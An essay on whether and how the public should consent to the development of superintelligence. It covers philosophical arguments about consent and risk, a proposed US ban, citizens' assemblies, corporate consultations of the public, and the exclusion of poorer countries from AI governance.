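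If each of eight billion people had a veto, a single refusal would stop the project. The same rule would have stopped most of the large engineering projects that made societies rich, since nearly all of them put some bystander at risk. Without the veto, people bear risks they have refused. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, objects that any weaker arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so should not be called informed consent. Häggström accepts the dilemma and concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't suit projects on this scale.

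Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, raises the same problem, and Häggström considers it perhaps the closest analogy to AI in the literature on consent. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) discusses the Oxford Principles, which are proposed rules for governing such work. They would require researchers, wherever possible, to notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" to obtain their prior informed consent, so the research could go ahead without that consent.

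Häggström's answer is collective consent, in which a population agrees to a shared risk through a legitimate procedure and individuals give up their vetoes. In 2025 he described this as democratic elections with campaigns centred on AI risk and voters well informed about it, and said that none of this existed. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he set a more definite minimum, the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He has not said how large a solid majority must be, or whether people would vote once on the whole enterprise or again before each major release. The second question matters because risks add up, and voters who accepted a 2% risk once would not thereby have accepted it 35 times.

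Collective consent is still not informed consent by Hansson's standard, because the people who lose the vote face the risk anyway. They do get an equal say, which is a fair exchange in most democratic decisions, partly because the losers can campaign to reverse the result at the next election. But a later election could not reverse an extinction, or bring back relatives who died during a long pause that some voters had opposed. Irreversibility is a reason to require more than a bare majority, although a higher threshold for launching also gives more power to people who prefer to wait.

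In another form of collective consent, a trustee decides for the group. Downes, in *When One Affects Many*, summarises a proposal by Anouk Ruhaak for personal data, where one person's agreement often exposes other people. The group's rights would be managed by a fiduciary, who has a legal duty to put the group's interests first. A similar trustee could speak for children or the very ill in a decision about AI. But Ruhaak also argues that consent is meaningless without the ability to opt out, and no trustee could opt a child out of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

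Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, would give public opinion a smaller role. They discuss the Moral Machine, a study that collected millions of people's views on how self-driving cars should behave in emergencies, and argue that such preferences should inform policy but cannot settle it directly. On that approach, a worldwide majority for or against superintelligence would be important evidence, but somebody would still have to examine the reasons behind it.

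### What could be justified to each person

A risk might also be acceptable if we can justify it to each person who bears it, whether or not they have agreed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if the people affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on her own behalf, so many small gains cannot simply add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. When the harm is only possible, we need to decide whether to judge her objection before or after we know the outcome.

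Judging a policy ex ante means assessing people's prospects beforehand. A vaccine that prevents a common fatal disease but kills one child in a million passes easily, because every child is safer with it. Judging a policy ex post means assessing how people actually fare, so someone who dies can object to the full loss of her life, however unlikely her death was.

Ex post and ex ante reasoning both have awkward results. Aeroplanes sometimes crash and kill people on the ground. Judged ex post, those deaths seem to outweigh any passenger's convenience, so nobody should fly. Flying is fine when judged ex ante, because the risk to each person on the ground is tiny. But ex ante reasoning would also seem to permit a compulsory lottery in which everyone gains a little from medical experiments that are certain to kill one participant.

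Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 7%. A healthy twenty-year-old has a 99% chance of surviving those ten years. Her chance of living to enjoy the results is therefore 80% if developers launch now and 92% if they wait, so she has an ex ante objection to haste. A patient with a few months to live also has an 80% chance if developers launch now and the treatments reach him in time, but no chance if they wait ten years. His ex ante objection to delay is much stronger than hers to haste, because delay would lower his chance by 80 percentage points and haste would lower hers by 12.

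If we compare people one at a time, as Scanlon does, the dying man has the stronger claim. Adding up everyone's chances instead favors waiting. At the present death rate, roughly 8% of the people now alive would die during the ten years, and each would lose an 80% chance of a much longer life. The other 92% would each see their chance improve by 13 percentage points, so their combined gain is nearly twice the combined loss. The conflict between the young and the dying is therefore also about whether the number of people on each side should matter.

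The ex post view seems to favor the young woman, but it would forbid every launch, just as a universal veto would. If an early launch fails, she loses sixty years of ordinary life, while the patient loses a few months. If developers wait, he dies of his illness, which they did not cause. But a launch in ten years might kill her too. If her death counts in full however unlikely it is, risks of 20%, 7% and one in a million are equally objectionable.

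Scanlon avoids that result by asking how much care people take. In a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*, an online philosophy discussion, he reasons that people who meet a suitable standard of care have done enough to protect others, and that those who would benefit from an activity can object to stricter rules. The person who posted the passage found it absurd that a popular project could be justified in this way to the people it harms. For advanced AI, the standard would have to be very high, and when Häggström criticizes the companies' tests, he is in effect claiming that they fall short of it. The dying patient can also object if the standard is too strict, because he may lose his only chance.

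Neither kind of reasoning can justify the launch to someone who would gain nothing from it. Even a perfect justification would not be consent, because someone might refuse the launch even if it would improve their prospects.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. The statement turned the demand for consent into a political one. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Expert agreement would therefore not be enough if the public still objected.

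*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who agree on little else. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". A count on the institute's website later stood at 134,015 signatures, fewer than two for every 100,000 people alive. The signatories want the world's consent to be sought, but they are too few to show whether the world would give it.

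The sentence leaves open which public has to agree, how strongly, and who would declare that it had. Russell, one of its signatories, plays down the prohibition and describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which emphasizes scientific agreement more than public agreement. One reader might accept an American opinion poll as "public buy-in", while Häggström would want more than four billion people to agree.

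Several signatories distinguish between superintelligence and AI tools that could help sick people. Among them are Moore, who wants rapid development of tools that help to cure diseases, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. If such tools can find the cures, dying patients lose much less when developers wait for consent before building superintelligence.

### A bill without a vote

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as either a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

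The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

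In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders argued that a few technology magnates should not decide humanity's future, and that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine" it. His bill gives neither group a direct vote. The ban is permanent, and the sponsors' summary mentions no referendum or other test of public agreement that could end it. A new department, advised by a board of experts, would decide when the pause ends. The United States would seek agreements with other governments, which might make people in other countries safer, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to consult them.

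Critics argue that the ban would reach much further than superintelligence. It also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Roll Call reports that the traits also include the capacity to help design biological weapons. A drug-discovery system that could also design toxins might be covered, even though many supporters of a ban want to keep narrow medical tools of this kind.

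The think tank ITIF (2026) called the plan "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs sooner and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the pause would not apply to all AI. Some of the people who build these systems support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed it, saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

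Cappelletti judged in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was promoting a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would cover only AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it.

### Deaths that nobody agreed to

People who are dying of diseases did not consent to the present state of medicine either. Two prominent opponents of superintelligence warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom, in a passage that Häggström quotes, writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If organising a worldwide decision took five years, about 310 million people would die in that time at the current rate.

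Defenders of consent can reply that a developer who launches a dangerous system imposes a new risk on people, while nobody imposes old age. This distinction weakens if a cure is within reach and a law prevents anyone from supplying it. A government that kept a safe drug from a dying man would share some responsibility for his death. But superintelligence differs from a drug because he could not take the risk alone. A terminally ill patient who tries an experimental medicine risks his own last few months, whereas launching superintelligence would also risk the sixty years that a twenty-year-old might have left.

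In practice, no institution could collect the consent Häggström asks for. Even if everyone living in a country with free and fair elections voted in favour, they would make up well under half the world's population. The United Nations represents governments, not their citizens. For now, his condition would therefore be a prohibition with no agreed way to lift it, even though he rejects requiring universal consent for that very reason. Representative surveys or citizens' assemblies could provide some of the missing evidence, but neither has the authority to commit anyone.

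The lack of a procedure for getting people's agreement does not make it acceptable to go ahead without it. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they cannot ask him and can reasonably presume that he wants to live, but most people can be asked about advanced AI.

A fair worldwide vote, if someone created one, would greatly strengthen people with little power, because poor people and citizens of countries without an AI industry make up most of the electorate. It might do nothing for people with little time. If roughly 8% of people will die within ten years, they would be too few to win even if all of them voted for faster development. Many of the sickest could not vote, and some would die before the votes were counted. Voters could protect them by funding medical research during the pause, or by looking separately at how the old and the ill had voted, but could not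 exempt them from the result.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for writing about the timing of superintelligence without mentioning consent. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint from readers online. He says that in his surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, but setting out the risks and benefits is still useful. His paper does this for superintelligence, and he considers who ought to decide a separate question. He also expects that the processes that settle the outcome will be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question for most people is how to nudge those processes.

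Bostrom is right that an analysis of people's interests does not take the decision away from them. Voters need such an analysis to give informed consent, because they would be badly informed if they had never seen an estimate of how delay would harm people who are dying, or had never heard of the risk of extinction. His prediction about illegitimate processes is a weaker defence. It may be accurate, and it may help an official choose between imperfect options, but it does not give a developer the right to act without permission. In his 2025 paper, Häggström considers the argument that someone else will build the technology if one company does not. He accepts that this argument helps explain the companies' behaviour but denies that it excuses them.

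## The case for giving affected people a say through public deliberation

No institution can hold the worldwide vote that Häggström asks for, so advocates of public deliberation would start smaller. Organisers would gather a few dozen or a few thousand ordinary people, give them time to study a question about AI, and pass their conclusions to the companies and governments that decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that even appeals on the public's behalf tend to leave the public out. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI to benefit society, but they did not propose asking the public what it wanted.

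A small group can also be better informed than an electorate. One vote in billions almost never changes a result, so few voters have a reason to spend days reading about the risks of AI. A member of a group of forty has a much better reason, and the organisers can provide experts and pay her for her time. Supporters hope that the group will reach roughly the conclusions that the whole population would reach if everyone had the same time and help.

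### Forty people drawn by lot

A mini-public is a small group of people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers tend to call a larger one a citizens' assembly and a smaller one a citizens' jury. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

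Switzerland's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random. The organisers sent each person a questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether they would spend four days discussing it. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 volunteered. Graduates made up 44% of those who replied but 49% of the volunteers, so choosing among the volunteers purely at random would have favoured graduates. The organisers therefore adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the region's population in age, sex, education and politics. Of the 40 people who took part, 37.5% were graduates.

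They met over two weekends. On the first, they heard from and questioned a professor of AI, two members of parliament and other specialists, then sorted their concerns into eight sets of issues. On the second, they cut these to five, drafted proposals in small groups, and settled the wording in a full session, with the text on a large screen so everyone could watch the edits. The 20 final proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit good practice.

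Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measure, and only among people who volunteer. Very few of the 40 were unemployed, and most of their households had enough money or more than enough. Someone too ill to travel could not have attended. Even a random draw would often miss small groups. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so 40 people drawn at random from the world's population would have a 73% chance of including no one in their last year of life. Organisers who want dying patients represented have to reserve places for them or find someone to speak for them.

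The choice of experts may influence a group too. The main speaker in Lausanne, Marcel Salathé, works at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped pay for it. One of the assembly's proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. On average, members also said they thought better of AI at the end than at the start. They may simply have learned more about it, and they rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Still, an assembly organised by a trade union or a hospital might have heard different speakers and made different proposals.

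No authority had promised to act on the results, which EPFL offers as a "working basis" for debate. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, treats acting on the results as a separate stage of the process. Ireland acted on an assembly's results through a binding referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens studied the country's near-total ban on abortion and recommended changing it, and in 2018 voters removed the ban from the constitution.

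Ireland has not yet held a national citizens' assembly on AI. A platform of patient organisations, scientists and industry convened a jury of 24 people, which met from September to December 2024 and asked for strong regulation of AI in health care (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025). A parliamentary committee then included a national assembly on AI among 85 recommendations (*Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, Irish Legal News). The committee repeated the call in June 2026, and its vice-chair urged the government to act (*Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, Fine Gael, 2026). In Scotland, 99 people attended a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026, and the resulting report also recommends a citizens' assembly (*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, University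 of Edinburgh).

### Mapping opinions online

Online opinion-mapping reaches more people for less money, but its participants need not meet one another or hear from experts. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to shape technology, used it in 2023 to write a set of principles for a chatbot. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults and asked them to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. Anyone who had cast 30 votes could add statements for others to vote on. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals they could not put into practice.

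The software, called Polis, places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups. In this case it found two. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a minority from being outvoted. If the two groups are the same size, and 95% of one but only 30% of the other agree with a statement, it has more than 60% support overall but scores below 0.3. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it.

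They then trained two models that differed only in their principles. About half the concepts in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its product worse.

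It is weaker evidence about what people would want after thinking hard. The researchers' example statements included one that the AI should protect free speech, even when the content is offensive, and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. A participant could agree with both without saying how the model should handle conflicts between them, whereas forty people in a room would probably have had to argue about it.

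The exercise left out everyone outside the United States. It also left out Americans who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because their answers in a pilot had caused problems with the data. These people would still be affected by the results, and there may have been many of them. In a survey the researchers cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

Anthropic was not obliged to use the public's list. It took one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, according to its 2024 documentation for the Claude 3 models. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with comments from Claude and some outside experts. Landemore objects that Anthropic had already proved public input works and lacked only "the will to use it".

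### What other companies asked

In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of involving the public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes several difficulties. Most teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, and some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from the Philippines held discussions in several local languages, which the available speech-recognition tools transcribed badly. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company that consults the public only once may act on views people no longer hold.

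One team's method produced chatbot guidelines that more than 72% each of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccines. But in every session a few people felt strongly that restricting a chatbot's answers was wrong, and the majority outvoted them. OpenAI promised to build on these prototypes and set up a team to do so. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks the results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

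In its main exercise, in 2025, the new team asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts and explain their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people and the model agreed about 80% of the time and mostly disagreed on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

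Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its staff decided in internal reviews which changes to adopt, postpone or reject. The staff were less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. Nobody checked with the participants that the new wording reflected what they had meant. But OpenAI adopted some changes and told the public that it had rejected others, so a participant who disagreed with a rejection would at least have known about it.

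Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys people before and after they discuss a question in small groups. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual-reality platform. Nora Sulots reports that a later forum on chatbots included 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In November 2025 Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in consulting 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab calls that collaboration unprecedented. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Answers to both would help a firm plan a product, but neither question lets participants object to the product itself.

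The Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project has run since 2025, have a wider reach, though the organisation's own totals differ. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives seven rounds with more than 6,000 people. According to its *Global Dialogues*, participants join an online session of 15 to 60 minutes, much shorter than the four days in Lausanne.

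The sessions recruit through Prolific, a platform where people sign up to take part in studies. This may distort the results even when the sample's demographics match the population's. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared an American sample from Prolific with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the representative sample. The gap could be larger in poorer countries, since villagers without a reliable internet connection cannot join such a platform.

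The organisers say that Meta, Cohere and several governments have drawn on the findings. In earlier exercises, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute promised to take the public's views into account, and the organisers ask new partners for the same promise. A company can keep this promise by reading the results, even if it doesn't change its plans. No developer in these exercises agreed beforehand to follow the outcome. The companies also asked the public mainly how their products should behave, and kept decisions about the pace of development and the division of the gains for themselves.

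### Votes on data centers

American voters have had more direct power over the buildings that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry lost nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

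A local measure usually takes effect if it passes, even if the developer opposes it. These voters had influence because the companies needed land and permits in their area. They could tell without an expert briefing that they disliked their electricity bills.

A town that votes on a data center can decide only whether it is built within the town's limits. The company may build it in another state, or in a country where the neighbors have no vote. If enough towns refuse, they could slow AI development as a whole without anyone having debated whether that was a good idea, and a patient in another country who hopes for a cure would have had no say. Local votes therefore give power to one group of affected people and leave out most of the others. Deliberative exercises can include people from seventy countries, but the participants can't make anyone act on their conclusions.

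### What AIDS patients won

People with AIDS in the United States gained a formal part in decisions about drugs that might save them. In the 1980s they usually died within a few years of diagnosis, while a new drug could take longer than that to pass through trials and approval. The sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996) how patients and their allies changed this. In October 1988 members of ACT UP, a protest group, besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Other activists taught themselves virology and statistics, and criticised trials that gave placebos to dying people or barred them from taking other medicines.

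Officials gave way on access to drugs and on representation. Under a policy called the parallel track, patients who could not join a trial could take a promising drug while the trial was running, and thousands received didanosine this way before its approval in 1991. Activists also became voting members of the committees that planned government-funded AIDS trials. They served as proxies for many patients who were too ill, too poor or too afraid of public exposure to attend. Most of those who gained influence were educated white men, and women and Black patients had less influence.

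The representatives did not always ask for faster approval. In 1994 one group of activists urged the Food and Drug Administration to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, because patients were taking earlier drugs without knowing whether they worked. Other activists were furious. This is a good reason to have patients on the committee, since an official who assumed that dying people always want drugs sooner would have missed the disagreement.

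This history is only an analogy for advanced AI, and it fails on the most important point, which is who bears the risk. A patient who took didanosine mostly risked his own life, while an early launch of superintelligence would risk everyone's. Early drug approval could also harm later patients by leaving doctors with poor evidence, but it would not harm people without the disease. The precedent therefore supports including dying patients in the decision, but not letting them make it alone.

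AIDS patients also had leverage over researchers, who could not run trials without them. Patients who disliked a trial could drop out or secretly share their pills, which ruined the data. Dying people today lack this leverage over AI companies, which can train new models without their cooperation.

### Being asked without being heard

Parthasarathy and Katzman, in *Bringing Power In*, argue that researchers sometimes ask marginalised groups for input but give them "no meaningful power to shape priorities or influence results". Participants may end up more alienated. Payment does not solve the problem by itself. A Google contractor gave homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone, which photographed them to improve facial recognition. The men had not given informed consent, and nobody had asked them whether the technology was a good idea.

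They describe a better example, in which computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh went to meetings of residents worried about pollution from a nearby factory. The residents had chosen the problem, and the researchers built and rebuilt an air-monitoring system to suit them. It combined smoke images and wind data with the residents' own reports of smells. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review the factory, and later that year its owner announced that it would close. The residents succeeded partly because a regulator with power over the factory already existed. People with evidence about the most capable AI models often have no such regulator to take it to.

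Defenders of consultation can answer that weak forms of it may lead to stronger ones. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who had deliberated became more confident that the public could help guide AI, which might lead them to demand more. A published record of what people asked for also makes it harder for a company to claim that everyone agrees with it. But the three years since Anthropic's experiment are not encouraging. A company could show that it was serious by naming in advance the decisions it would leave to an assembly, or by promising to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a proposal.

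The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is desirable. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the demand for democratic legitimacy applies to political power, and that most uses of AI do not involve such power. His argument seems right for a program that recommends films, but it is much less convincing for a system that might kill people who never chose to use it, or for White House officials who decide which models the public may have.

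Himmelreich also thinks that broad participation would duplicate the work of legislatures, regulators and courts, and he would rather make those institutions more democratic. That is reasonable for ordinary products. But the main American safety agreement is voluntary, the government has not published its framework for releasing models, and making Congress more democratic would not give the girl in Azerbaijan a vote in American elections.

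His objection about the time participation takes is stronger. Poor people are least able to give that time, so a system that depends on it may increase the influence of people who are better off. The make-up of the Swiss assembly supports his point. Choosing participants by lottery limits the problem, because forty people who meet for four days give up 160 days in total, and a government could easily pay for their wages, travel and childcare. A consultation open to everybody has no such limit and tends to attract people with time to spare.

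Himmelreich also warns that participants can have moral blind spots. The members in Lausanne asked for protection of Swiss jobs, authors and data, but none of their 20 proposals would share AI's gains with poorer countries. One would expect this from a group drawn from a single rich region. Including foreigners or advocates for absent groups might help, but the organisers would then have to decide who deserves a seat, and people would dispute their choice.

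A blog post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests a division of labour that meets some of these worries. An assembly would decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Specialists would investigate technical failures, because that work must be done quickly and sometimes in secret. For example, the assembly would decide how much catastrophic risk is worth taking for an earlier cure, since that is partly a question of values, and experts would estimate the size of the risk.

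### An assembly for the whole world

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. It compares the companies and countries racing to build AI to hunters after a stag. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch the stag and eat for days. But any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead one competitor gains by racing ahead.

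Such a hunt can easily fail, even if each hunter will probably stay. Suppose a hare is worth half as much as a share of the stag. A hunter should stay only if he thinks it more than 50% likely that all the others will. With five others who decide independently, he has to be about 87% sure that each one will stay. Landemore and Tang conclude that the competitors need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems, but those evaluators judge the companies against limits that the companies set. An assembly representing all of humanity would be a more credible witness.

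The argument depends on every competitor preferring a shared slowdown to winning the race. A government that would rather win has more reason to race if it is assured that its rivals have slowed down. An assembly also could not inspect a data center or punish anyone, so it would still rely on evaluators and governments.

A full assembly would take years, so Landemore proposes starting with a consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and local and national assemblies leading up to a global one could replace it. The result would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Connected by Data's campaign *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* similarly aims to bring citizens' deliberation into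 international talks on AI.

Each of the three chatbots has about a billion monthly users. Even if nobody used more than one of them, some five billion people would be missing from the first draft, including most of the very poor. Landemore acknowledges that the sample would be unrepresentative, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them rather than throwing them out. This comparison assumes there will be time for corrections. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' outputs often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries, so a model that summarised humanity's answers might distort them.

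Choosing participants by worldwide lottery would do far more for people with little power. Of 1,000 people drawn at random, about 100 would live on less than $3 a day, and well over half would come from countries without free and fair elections. No parliament or company board has a similar makeup. The organisers would need to pay for travel, interpreters and lost earnings, and some governments might stop their citizens from attending or tell them what to say.

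The same lottery would bring in only about eight people who would die within the year without a cure, and an assembly that took several years to organise would come too late for them. If the assembly met while developers kept working, its deliberation would not delay any cure. A dying member would be worse off only if the others voted to slow development, and he could first tell them what he would lose.

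## The case for giving excluded countries a seat and their own capacity

A global assembly would include people from poor countries as private citizens. Other writers want Global Majority countries themselves to hold power over AI, through their governments, universities and companies. These countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America and Asia, have most of the world's people but little of its AI industry. These writers argue that consultation and charity are not enough, because a company can ignore the advice it asks for and a donor can stop giving.

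Suppose a health ministry in a poor country relies on an American model to read chest X-rays. If the supplier doubles its price, the ministry must pay or stop using it. If the US government blocks exports of the model, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, the ministry loses access at any price. The country could argue against the block if it had a seat where governments write the rules, and a model of its own would let the ministry carry on even if the block stayed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) calls this kind of dependence a form of technological colonialism and adds that systems built on Western data often work badly in the countries that have to buy them.

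### What poor countries stand to lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poor countries are more exposed than rich ones to systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks. Their economic argument starts with the cheap labour that many poor countries sell to rich ones. A bank in London, for example, may hire a call centre in Manila because wages there are lower. If an AI system can answer the calls for less, the bank brings the work home, and money that used to pay Filipino wages goes to an AI company, probably an American one. Factories could also move back to rich countries once robots are good enough. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they could tax more of the companies that gain.

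AI could also make wars deadlier, and Africa alone had around 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020. Dictators could use AI to stay in power, propagandists could manipulate people more effectively, and foreign systems could crowd out local cultures. Developers could also lose control of an advanced system, which could cause deaths on a scale up to human extinction. Abungu and colleagues point to Myanmar as a warning about technology that arrives faster than a society can adapt. The share of its people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The internet brought them information and work, but people also used the new platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence.

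The argument about jobs rests on a forecast that will be wrong if AI mostly makes workers in poor countries more productive, but the argument about catastrophe doesn't depend on that forecast. A government can subsidise its call centres or pass a law against election propaganda, but no domestic policy will protect its citizens from a system that escapes control in California. To protect them, it needs influence over the developer or the government that supervises the developer. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have, while acknowledging that the countries' own bargaining power is weak.

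### What keeps them out

*Voice and Access in AI*, an Oxford white paper by Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), examines why these countries have so little influence. One reason is a shortage of computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves a tenth for the other 191 members of the United Nations. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, about a seventh of Barbados's annual GDP. In low-income countries, only 27% of people use the internet.

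Talented people leave for places with better computers and higher pay, which makes it harder to build anything at home. Developers also train their models mostly on English and a few other widely written languages, which favours rich countries. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), models perform far worse in many other languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them.

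Security restrictions are harder to remove because there is a good reason for them. A drug-discovery model could also design toxins, so the states that lead in AI limit what they export. Those limits may keep a dangerous tool from an enemy, but they also shut out countries that pose no threat.

For the near term, Adan and colleagues recommend better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. For access to the models themselves, they consider options ranging from a country building its own model to structured access, in which its people use a foreign model on terms set by the developer. To reassure the leading states, they propose looking for shared interests, designing institutions that let more countries take part, and providing assurance that wider access is safe. Most of these steps would take years, and none would by itself let an excluded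 country's government influence what a leading AI company builds next.

### Forty experts and a two-day meeting

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and both include poor countries by design. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on non-military AI and publish a report each year. The panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The UN's *FAQ* states that neither is a regulatory or enforcement body.

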